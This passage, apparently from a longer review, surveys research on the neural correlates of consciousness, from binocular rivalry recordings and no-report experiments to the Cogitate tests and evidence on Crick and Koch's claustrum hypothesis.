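In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows one image to a person's left eye and a very different one to the right. The person may briefly see a blend, but mostly sees one image for a few seconds, then the other, in irregular alternation. Since neither image changes, a neuron that responds only to the stimulus should keep firing at the same rate, while a neuron that follows what the person sees should change its rate whenever the perceived image switches.

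Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained macaques to signal which image they saw while the researchers recorded from single neurons. They included periods with only one image to check whether the monkeys were signaling correctly. According to Crick and colleagues, only about 10 percent of neurons in V1 followed the percept, and only weakly. In the intermediate areas V4 and MT, the share was roughly 40 percent, and some of those neurons fired most when the monkey did not see their preferred image. In the inferior temporal cortex, near the top of the visual hierarchy, as many as 95 percent of the relevant neurons followed the percept almost completely. A neuron there might fire when the monkey signaled that it saw a face and fall silent when it signaled the other image, even though the face was still in front of one eye.

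These results fit the V1 hypothesis well, though not perfectly. Crick and Koch had said that no V1 neurons directly correlate with what we see, but a few did correlate weakly. Feedback from higher areas could explain this, but the recordings could not establish that it did.

### Recordings from human patients

Neurosurgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Gabriel Kreiman, Itzhak Fried and Koch recorded from single neurons in such patients for *Single-neuron correlates of subjective vision in the human medial temporal lobe* (2002). They used flash suppression, an effect related to rivalry. A person sees an image with one eye, and when the experimenter flashes a different image to the other eye, the first image disappears from view although it is still in front of the first eye. Because the effect is reliable, the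 experimenter knows what the person sees at each moment.

The researchers recorded from the hippocampus, the amygdala and neighboring regions. Two-thirds of the neurons that responded selectively to particular images followed what the patients saw, and none responded to an image while it was suppressed. Unlike the monkeys, the patients had not spent months training for the task, so training cannot explain the result.

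But most of these neurons are probably not part of the NCC. Crick and Koch had dismissed the hippocampus as inessential in 1990. A neuron can follow the percept because it receives the outcome of conscious vision, perhaps to store it in memory.

More recent recordings raise a similar problem outside the cortex. Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, applied vibrations to the palms of patients awake during brain surgery. The vibrations were so faint that the patients felt only about half of them. Of 35 neurons recorded in the thalamus and the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure beneath it, 8 fired differently depending on whether the patient felt the vibration. The difference began about 160 milliseconds after the vibration, well before the patients answered aloud. Six of the eight fired more when the patient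 felt nothing. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the subthalamic nucleus may raise the threshold a sensation must cross without encoding the sensation itself. In Crick and Koch's terms, that would make it closer to an enabling factor than to a correlate of feeling a touch, though eight neurons, each from a different patient, are limited evidence.

### Why brain scans seemed to disagree

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen, produced different results for V1. In 2000 Alex Polonsky and colleagues scanned people who were looking at a high-contrast pattern with one eye and a low-contrast pattern with the other. The signal in V1 rose and fell with the pattern they perceived, and these changes were more than half as large as those seen when the researchers physically switched the patterns. The effect was about as strong in V1 as in the visual areas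 above it. In 2001 Frank Tong and Stephen Engel found an even larger effect in the part of V1 that corresponds to the blind spot.

Monkeys and humans might differ, or fMRI and recordings from neurons might measure different things. Alexander Maier and colleagues tested the second possibility in 2008 by using both methods on the same monkeys. They made a visible target vanish from the monkeys' perception by surrounding it with moving dots. The fMRI signal in V1 fell when the target vanished, but the neurons' firing hardly changed. Slow electrical fluctuations, which partly reflect the signals arriving at an area, changed somewhat. The scans had probably picked up input to V1 from elsewhere in the brain, whereas Crick and Koch's hypothesis was about the firing of V1's neurons.

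Attention was another possible cause, since people usually attend to the image they see in rivalry. In 2011 Masataka Watanabe and colleagues varied attention and visibility separately in human volunteers. The signal in V1 depended strongly on whether people attended to the target and barely on whether they could see it.

The scans therefore don't refute the hypothesis, but an experiment with magnetic stimulation is harder to reconcile with it. A magnetic pulse over the human motion area makes people see a moving flash. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh reported in 2001 that a second pulse, applied over V1 a few hundredths of a second later, could abolish the flash or its motion. Seeing the movement seemed to require signals to return from the motion area to V1. Crick and Koch could call this a necessary condition, as they had allowed in 1998. But if V1 has to take part in the exchange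 at the moment of seeing, it is no longer obvious why V1 should be excluded from the minimal set of events that make up the correlate.

### Seeing without reporting

Logothetis's monkeys signaled what they saw, and people in most experiments press a button or answer a question. The brain activity that differs between "seen" and "unseen" may therefore reflect attending to the image, remembering it, deciding what to answer or preparing the response. Researchers call this the report confound, and it matters most for the front of the brain, which handles much of this processing.

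One remedy is to infer what people see from their eyes instead of asking them to report it. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed people rival images that drew the eyes in different directions or differed in brightness, so the researchers could tell from eye movements and pupil size which image was dominant. Brain scans showed widespread activity in the frontal cortex when people pressed buttons to report each switch. Much of this activity disappeared when they only watched, while activity in visual and parietal areas remained.

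The psychologist Michael Pitts and colleagues used a different method, described in *The No-Report Paradigm*. They recorded brain waves from the scalp in three phases. In the first, an unexpected shape appeared in the background while volunteers did a distracting task. When questioned afterward, at least half of the volunteers said they had not noticed it. The questions alerted everyone to the shape, so in the second phase they noticed it while still doing the distracting task. In the third phase, the shape became the target. Comparing the first two phases isolates the effect of noticing the shape, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of using it for a task.

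Earlier experiments had linked consciousness to gamma activity and to the P3, a large wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. In Pitts's experiments, both depended on the task and not on whether people noticed the shape. The gamma result is further evidence against a special role for 40 hertz. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* reports that a smaller signal over the back of the head, at about 200 to 300 milliseconds, appeared whenever people were aware of the shape. An earlier signal, at 160 to 220 milliseconds, appeared whether or not people had noticed the shape, so the researchers took it to reflect unconscious processing.

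That last step assumes that people who say they noticed nothing saw nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes five experiments with more than 25,000 people in which groups who denied noticing an unexpected stimulus still reported some of its features more accurately than chance. Perhaps some of these people saw it dimly and were reluctant to say so. If so, some of the activity that Pitts and colleagues called unconscious could have accompanied faint experiences.

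No-report experiments have another limit: people who don't have to answer can still think about what they see. Removing the report also doesn't always eliminate activity in the front of the brain. In 2022 Vishal Kapoor and colleagues recorded from many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that watched rival moving patterns and reported nothing. The researchers inferred what the monkeys saw from their eye movements, and could also read it from the neurons' firing. No-report experiments had considerably weakened the case for the front of the brain, but had not refuted it.

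### A hot zone at the back of the brain

In 2016 Koch, Giulio Tononi and two colleagues proposed that the correlates of particular experiences lie mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, spanning parts of the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes. They relied partly on the no-report experiments. They also pointed out that electrical stimulation of the back of the brain often makes patients see or feel something specific, while stimulation of the front rarely does. Patients have also remained conscious after surgeons removed large parts of their frontal lobes. Tononi and Koch (2008) had already noted that the prefrontal cortex is less active during vivid dreams, which is consistent with the proposal.

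The surgical evidence is hard to interpret. Crick and colleagues recall a patient whose surgeon, Walter Dandy, removed the right frontal lobe because of a tumor and then, three weeks later, the left. The patient lost consciousness immediately and died a week later without regaining it. Dandy blamed damage to the corpus striatum, a structure deep in the brain, rather than the loss of the frontal lobes. Other patients stayed conscious after losing prefrontal cortex, but surgeons rarely removed all of it on both sides, so what was left may have been enough. Those who think the front of the brain supports consciousness add that its neurons may represent an experience in a widely distributed pattern, which stimulation at one point would not reproduce.

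Koch's new position removed the main support for his 1995 argument. If experience does not depend on the front of the brain, V1's lack of a direct connection to the front is no reason to exclude it. The case against V1 now has to rest on the recordings and on the mismatches between V1 activity and perception, as Block had more or less advised.

### The bet and the Cogitate experiments

In 1998, Koch and David Chalmers attended the second conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, which was about the neural correlates of consciousness, as Chalmers recalled on WYSO (2023). Late one night in a bar, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. They settled the bet in New York in June 2023, as Nautilus' *Finding the Neural Correlates of Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* (2023) reported. Koch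 conceded and brought the wine. He then offered to repeat the bet for another 25 years, and Chalmers accepted, saying he hoped to lose but suspected he would win, according to Closer To Truth's *Crick and Koch's Neural Correlates of Consciousness*.

Lepauvre and Melloni write in *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness* that researchers have done a huge number of studies and proposed many correlates, but that there is no account most of the field accepts.

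At the same New York meeting, researchers presented the first results of the Cogitate Consortium, which had set out to test rival theories with experiments that could count against them. Supporters of two theories agreed in advance on the experiments and on what each theory predicted, and other researchers ran the experiments. Integrated information theory, which Tononi proposed and Koch had by then come to support, places consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and others developed from Bernard Baars's ideas, holds that information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it across the brain.

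More than 250 people took part, according to Ferguson (2025), in *Prof. Michael Pitts and Cogitate Consortium Publish Study on Human Consciousness*. They looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for between half a second and a second and a half, and responded only to a few targets, so the researchers could examine many clearly visible images that required no response. Some participants lay in fMRI scanners, some had the magnetic fields of their brains measured, and some were epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. The consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025. They covered three predictions:

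| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of the experience? | The back of the cortex is enough | The prefrontal cortex carries it too | Both regions carried the category of the image, but the front carried little about other features, such as which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is seen | A burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Activity in some areas at the back lasted as long as the image; the second burst was generally missing |
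| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and the visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between the front and early visual areas |

Each theory failed on a point its supporters had considered important, though both groups can offer an excuse. People with no reason to care when an image vanished may not have registered its disappearance, which could explain the missing burst. Surgeons place electrodes where the patient needs them, so the recordings could have missed synchrony at the back of the brain. Excuses made after the results count for less than predictions made beforehand, but neither of these is absurd.

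A more basic limitation was that everyone could see all the images clearly, so the experiments did not compare seen images with unseen ones, as binocular rivalry experiments do. Activity that lasts as long as an image may be part of the experience, or it may be visual processing that would continue without any experience.

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and complained that the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core. Members of the Cogitate team told The Transmitter (2025) that people rarely change their minds.

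Some researchers now doubt that there is one correlate to find. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) note that experiments have supported both theories that emphasize sensory areas and theories that emphasize cognition, and they try to reconcile the two by recasting Block's distinction. Biyu He goes further in *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness*, arguing that even within vision, where and when the relevant activity occurs depends on the circumstances. That would undermine Crick and Koch's working assumption that all forms of consciousness share one or a few mechanisms.

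### Is experience continuous?

Pitts, one of the leaders of Cogitate, has since questioned whether waking life is a continuous "stream" of conscious representations, as much of this work, including his own, assumes. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), he and the philosopher Francis Fallon argue that this assumption has led researchers to an impasse. They think experience may be more like ragtime, with uneven rhythms and offbeat notes.

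If they are right, many of the results above become harder to interpret. An experimenter who shows someone a face for a second and a half normally assumes that the person experiences the face the whole time. Cogitate's second question depended on this assumption, because activity that lasts as long as the image can match the experience only if the experience lasts that long too. In no-report experiments, where people watch an image without having to do anything about it, frontal activity may drop because it was never part of seeing, or because people are consciously seeing the image less of the time.

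This criticism applies less to Crick and Koch than to many of their successors, because they had already suggested in 2003 that vision is a series of snapshots of irregular length. But they still needed to know what a subject was seeing at a given moment to match it with the firing of neurons. If experience comes and goes without the subject noticing, researchers cannot learn this from a report given afterward, and asking during the experiment may cause the experience.

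## The claustrum hypothesis of 2005 and its tests

The last hypothesis Crick and Koch worked on together was that the claustrum, a thin sheet beneath the cortex, might make it possible for many percepts to form a single experience. Someone holding a rose, for example, smells it, sees its red petals and feels its stem as parts of one scene.

Crick finished a first draft of his and Koch's paper, *What is the function of the claustrum?*, on July 19, 2004, and was still revising it on July 28, the day he died. Koch recalled in Scientific American's *Neuronal "Superhub" Might Generate Consciousness* that Crick phoned on the way to the hospital and told him not to worry about the manuscript, then dictated corrections to his secretary from the clinic. On his deathbed Crick hallucinated a debate with Koch about the claustrum. The paper appeared in June 2005.

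### A thin sheet connected to most of the cortex

Each side of the brain has one claustrum. It lies between the insula, a region of cortex folded into the side of the brain, and the putamen, a deeper structure. Its thickness ranges from a fraction of a millimeter to several millimeters. In humans its volume is about 0.25 percent of the cortex's, yet almost every cortical area sends fibers to it and receives fibers from it.

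The claustrum's connections with the cortex are not uniform. A cortical area tends to connect with the nearest part of the claustrum, and the parts connected to different areas overlap only partly. Not every connection runs both ways. In macaques, anatomists had found fibers from the claustrum to V1 but none from V1 to the claustrum. Crick and Koch remarked that this would fit their earlier view that V1 is not part of the neural correlate of seeing.

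The claustrum has fewer types of neuron than the cortex, and no layers. Its most common neurons receive signals from the cortex and send signals back. Anatomists had found much the same mixture of cells throughout the claustrum, so Crick and Koch supposed that any difference between, say, its visual and auditory parts came from their inputs.

### From unified experience to a conductor

Crick and Koch started from the unity of experience. The neurons that respond to the different parts of an experience can be many centimeters apart, so they must exchange signals quickly to act together. Crick and Koch found that theorists of consciousness broadly agreed on this, including those who otherwise disagreed. The claustrum exchanges signals with nearly all the areas involved. Crick and Koch also asked why so many fibers converge on one small structure, when most of their routes would be shorter if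 the claustrum were spread evenly beneath the cortex. A plausible reason is that the signals need to come together in one place.

The argument is weakest where it infers function from wiring. Cortical areas have long direct connections with one another, and the thalamus also exchanges signals with most of the cortex. Crick and Koch replied that the thalamus has no obvious way of linking its separate parts. But nobody had found long-range connections inside the claustrum either, so they had to suggest how signals might spread there. Incoming fibers might branch over long distances, an undiscovered type of neuron might have very long branches, or chemical synapses might join the receiving branches of neighboring neurons.

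Their fourth suggestion was gap junctions, channels that carry electrical current directly from one neuron to the next. Inhibitory neurons joined by these channels might fire together 30 to 70 times a second and help distant parts of the cortex synchronize their firing. Crick and Koch had demoted synchrony in 2003, but it now became central to their thinking again.

Crick and Koch knew that such a hub might sound like a "Cartesian theater", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's mocking name for an imaginary place in the brain where everything comes together and consciousness happens. They preferred to compare the claustrum to the conductor of an orchestra whose players are the areas of the cortex. Without a conductor, the players can still play but drift out of time. In this comparison, the cortex supplies the sights, sounds and smells, and the claustrum only coordinates them.

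The comparison leads to fairly specific predictions about someone who has lost both claustra. The person should still respond to very familiar things and make the routine responses that Crick and Koch called zombie modes, such as moving the eyes toward a single moving spot. But the person might not perceive something complex or unfamiliar at all, or might be aware of only one feature, such as its color. Losing one claustrum would probably not be enough to cause these problems. Because the claustrum is too thin and curved for surgeons to remove cleanly, Crick and Koch proposed testing this by using genetic methods to silence it in mice. The mice would then have to learn that something unpleasant follows a neutral signal after a pause, a task that some researchers believe requires awareness.

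Crick and Koch did not predict that a person without claustra would be unconscious, although later writers often credit them with something close to that. *Neurotoxic lesions of the anterior claustrum influence cued fear memory in rats* reads the hypothesis as implying that lesions might cause unconsciousness. *Basolateral Amygdala Input to the Claustrum* (2026) calls it a proposal about the "seat of consciousness", which is closer to Dennett's Cartesian theater than to Crick and Koch's comparison of the claustrum to an orchestra conductor. The claustrum could integrate signals without being necessary for consciousness, so the two claims need separate evidence.

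### Do signals meet in the claustrum?

Deutch and Mathur (2015), in *The Claustrum*, say the 2005 paper was largely responsible for reviving research on the claustrum. Some of that research has borne out Crick and Koch's guesses about its internal wiring. Atilgan, Doody and colleagues (2022), in *Human lesions and animal studies link the claustrum to perception, salience, sleep and pain*, cite recordings from pairs of neurons that revealed inhibitory neurons densely connected by electrical synapses, which gap junctions form. Shelton, Oliver and colleagues (2025), in *Single neurons and networks in the mouse claustrum integrate input from widespread cortical sources*, applied a current to one end of the claustrum in slices of rodent brain and saw a wave of activity reach the other end within 10 to 15 milliseconds. The wave disappeared when they blocked the receptors for glutamate, a chemical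 transmitter, so gap junctions alone could not have carried it.

In monkeys, signals seem to mix much less freely. *New functional insights from the monkey claustrum* (Wulff and Mathur, 2026) discusses a study in which Lei and colleagues mapped the claustrum's connections using 91 macaques and found four zones. Three occupy separate territories: one connects with visual areas, another with areas for touch and movement, and the third with parts of the temporal lobe involved in memory. The fourth connects mainly with frontal, cingulate and parietal areas and overlaps the other three. Connections inside the claustrum stay within each zone, so signals from sight and touch have little opportunity to mix directly. Wulff and Mathur suggest that the overlapping zone might coordinate the others, but Lei and colleagues traced anatomy and did not record activity, so nobody yet knows whether it does.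 Lei and colleagues also found no input from V1, as Crick and Koch had hoped, though other primates do have that connection.

Recordings from awake monkeys agree with the anatomical evidence. Individual claustrum neurons respond mostly to one sense, according to Atilgan and colleagues. Neurons that responded to sound did not distinguish animal calls from other noises, and seemed to register change. In one of these studies, *A role of the claustrum in auditory scene analysis by reflecting sensory change*, two monkeys sat in a dark booth and only listened, so the recordings could show what drives the neurons but not what the monkeys experienced.

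Brain scans of people have not found the senses merging in the claustrum either. *High-resolution 7T fMRI reveals the visual zone of the human claustrum* reports a cluster that at first seemed to respond more to sight and sound together than its responses to each added together. But sound alone had pushed activity there below its resting level, which made the combined response look large by comparison. These results count against the idea that the senses merge in the claustrum, but less so against the idea that it acts as a conductor, which might adjust the timing of neurons that each respond to a single sense. Smythies, Edelstein and Ramachandran (2012), in *Hypotheses relating to the function of the claustrum*, propose a theory of this kind, in which the claustrum detects synchrony among the signals it receives and adjusts the synchronized signals it sends out.

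The best evidence for integration comes from mice. Shelton and colleagues stimulated fibers from two cortical areas in turn while recording from single claustrum neurons in brain slices. Of 259 neurons, 66 responded to both areas. The proportion was 61 percent for one pair of frontal areas but only 17 percent when one area was visual and the other auditory. In living mice, they monitored the fibers that run from the claustrum to the cortex while presenting flashes, tones and whisker touches. Nearly half of 1,364 fiber segments responded, and 35 percent of those did so only when two or more stimuli were presented together. However, signals from different senses may have combined before they reached the claustrum, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex.

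To test whether any of this affects behavior, Shelton and colleagues used a toxin to permanently silence claustrum neurons in 16 mice and gave 12 others a sham treatment. The mice learned that water came from one opening after a sound, a second after a light, and a third after both together. The silenced mice were as sensitive as the others to the sound or the light alone but less sensitive to the combination. Sensitivity here measures how well a mouse chose an opening after its signal and avoided it after the other signals. The two groups did equally well in a separate task in which the better of two openings kept changing.

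A deficit confined to combined stimuli is close to what Crick and Koch predicted. But the experiment measured only which openings the mice poked with their noses. A mouse with silenced neurons might have perceived the light and sound as one event but failed to use the combination as a cue. Mice also got their water even if they tried a wrong opening first, so they had little reason to be accurate. And the toxin targeted only the neurons that project to one region, the retrosplenial cortex, so the experiment did not show what happens to an animal with no working claustrum. The journal, *eLife*, rated the findings valuable and the evidence incomplete.

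At least in mice, single neurons in the claustrum combine input from several parts of the cortex, so the claustrum integrates signals in this limited sense. The evidence that it joins the senses into one percept is much weaker. *Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum* (2026) calls direct evidence for the broader hypothesis scarce, and suggests that laboratories may disagree partly because they study different parts of the claustrum.

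### Does consciousness depend on the claustrum?

The most famous evidence comes from a 54-year-old woman with epilepsy, whom Mohamad Koubeissi and colleagues described in 2014. Her doctors had implanted electrodes in her brain. When they passed a current of 14 milliamperes through a contact near her left claustrum for 3 to 10 seconds, she stopped reading, stared blankly and did not respond to commands. When the current stopped, she resumed reading from the same sentence and remembered nothing of the interruption. *The Claustrum in Relation to Seizures and Electrical Stimulation* (Kurada, Bayat and colleagues, 2019), which Koubeissi co-wrote, adds that the effect recurred the next day and that neither lower currents nor stimulation through neighboring contacts produced it.

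The case is striking, but the electrode contact was probably not in the claustrum. Koubeissi, Bartolomei and Picard placed it in the extreme capsule, the white matter between the claustrum and the insula, in a 2013 conference abstract, *Electrical Stimulation of A Brain Area Reversibly Interferes With Human Consciousness*. A strong current there could affect the insula and passing fibers as well as the claustrum. Atilgan and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may have driven so many claustrum neurons at once that they inhibited much of the cortex. That would show that the claustrum can interrupt consciousness, but not that consciousness needs it.

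The woman also may not have been unconscious. The doctors observed that she did not respond and later did not remember, but someone could have an experience without being able to respond or remember it afterward. Surgeons had already removed part of one hippocampus, as The Psychologist pointed out, so her memory may have been easier to disrupt than most people's. This is a severe form of the report problem, because the current may have prevented her both from reporting an experience at the time and from remembering it to report later.

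The woman's brain activity also does not fully fit the comparison of the claustrum to a conductor. Disturbing the claustrum should make activity across the cortex less synchronized, but during her lapses activity in frontal and parietal areas became more synchronized. Excessive synchrony may also disrupt consciousness, as some researchers think it does in seizures. But if both too little and too much synchrony count as support, this measurement cannot test the hypothesis.

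Five other patients had electrodes inside the claustrum. Bickel and Parvizi (2019), in *Electrical stimulation of the human claustrum*, stimulated one side or both and produced reflexive movements and odd sensations, including hot flashes, pressure in the mouth and a feeling around the left knee. Sham stimulation had no such effect. None of the patients lost consciousness, even when the researchers stimulated both sides strongly. Because these patients could describe what they felt, the study is better evidence about consciousness than any of the animal experiments. It does not flatly contradict the 2014 case, since Koubeissi's group had used a larger current for longer. Cheng, Zheng and Ren (2025), in *The Disruption of the Claustrum-Anterior Cingulate Cortex Pathway Impaired the Human Consciousness*, link impaired consciousness to a pathway between the claustrum and a frontal region. If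 consciousness depends on that pathway, a current in the white matter beside the claustrum might have much the same effect as one inside it.

Two experiments on rats cannot settle the question because they measured task performance and brain waves rather than consciousness itself. Kurada and colleagues report that stimulating the claustrum made rats worse at a task that required sustained attention, and that stronger currents had larger effects. Stimulating the nearby orbitofrontal cortex did not impair their performance. *Electrical Stimulation in the Claustrum Area Induces a Deepening of Isoflurane Anesthesia in Rat* reports that stimulation in anesthetized rats briefly changed brain waves to a pattern typical of deeper anesthesia.

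Damage to the claustrum should be more informative, because Crick and Koch made predictions about it. Atilgan and colleagues collected 38 published cases, 22 of them with damage on both sides. Eight patients had lost consciousness. None of the reports described a specific problem in combining information from different senses, though probably few doctors tested for one. The damage was more or less confined to the claustrum and the adjacent white matter in only seven cases, and those patients had little in common.

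The eight cases of lost consciousness are hard to interpret because nearly half of the 38 patients had seizures, which can cause unconsciousness by themselves. Seizures may also cause the damage to the claustrum. *Claustrum Involvement in New Onset Refractory Status Epilepticus* (2026) reviews 71 patients with prolonged seizures and abnormal scans of both claustra, and the abnormality appeared on average a week after the seizures began.

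The case of a man with Covid-19 is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim. He was disoriented and in a stupor, and scans showed lesions in both claustra and the white matter next to them. He recovered completely, although the lesions were still visible at a later examination. Some of the tissue may have been working despite its appearance, so the case does not prove that people can do without both claustra. Surgeons have also removed most or all of one claustrum along with a tumor, without lasting effects on movement, sensation or thought. Crick and Koch could accept that result because they expected an effect only if both claustra were lost.

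A study of 171 combat veterans with penetrating head injuries found that those with claustrum damage were no more likely than the others to have lost consciousness, but stayed unconscious for longer when they did. The claustrum may therefore help people regain consciousness, which would make it something like an enabling factor. The correlation is weak support for this, since an injury that reaches the claustrum also damages the surrounding tissue.

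Ordinary hospital scans cannot reliably separate the claustrum from the white matter around it, so the location of the damage is often a guess. Better scanners should help. *Multiscale characterization of the human claustrum from histology to MRI* found that a 7-tesla machine, several times stronger than most hospital scanners, recovers over half of the theoretically attainable anatomical detail. For now, the claim that consciousness depends on the claustrum rests mainly on the case of one woman, whose electrode was probably beside the claustrum, and the evidence from other patients is mostly against the claim.

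### What else the claustrum might do

Most researchers who study the claustrum now look for its function in attention, the control of thought, or sleep. The evidence for a role in attention comes largely from rodents. In one experiment, inhibiting the claustrum made animals worse at choosing between options only when there was a distraction. The animals were presumably conscious throughout, since they chose as well as usual when nothing distracted them. *Basolateral Amygdala Input to the Claustrum* adds that inhibition also impairs animals while they are learning an association, but not when they recall it.

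A related proposal is that the claustrum detects salient stimuli, those that stand out, such as a sudden noise or the smell of food to a hungry animal. Its neurons respond to novelty and change, which is consistent with this. But people who lose the ability to detect salience on one side often ignore that side altogether, and Atilgan and colleagues found no such neglect in reports of patients with damage to one claustrum.

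Wulff and Mathur think a consensus may be forming around cognitive control, though Mathur's own laboratory has produced much of the evidence. In their account, frontal areas activate the claustrum when a task becomes demanding, and the claustrum helps assemble the network of cortical areas the task requires. Human brain scans have shown activity in the claustrum just before a network used in introspection shuts down and one used for demanding tasks switches on. *The human claustrum supports cognitive networks for externally and internally driven task demands* (Stewart, Cormie and colleagues, June 2026) extended the account to tasks that people direct from within. The four zones in the macaque match separate cortical networks quite closely, as the account predicts, but this anatomical match does not show that the claustrum switches between them.

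This theory keeps much of Crick and Koch's idea of the claustrum as a conductor. The claustrum still synchronizes distant brain areas, and Wulff and Mathur suggest that it does so partly at gamma frequencies. But they drop the claim that this coordination produces unified experience. Researchers could test this difference in people by comparing tasks that are equally hard but differ in what the person sees, and by comparing tasks that show the same scene but make different demands.

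The remaining account links the claustrum to slow waves, in which large parts of the cortex fall silent and become active again together, as in deep sleep. In 2020 Narikiyo and colleagues found that stimulating the claustrum could trigger slow waves, and that genetically destroying its neurons weakened them. Stimulating the frontal cortex or the thalamus can also trigger slow waves, so the claustrum is probably one contributor among several. These experiments are still some of the clearest evidence that the claustrum coordinates the cortex, but it does so in a state in which people are often not conscious of anything.
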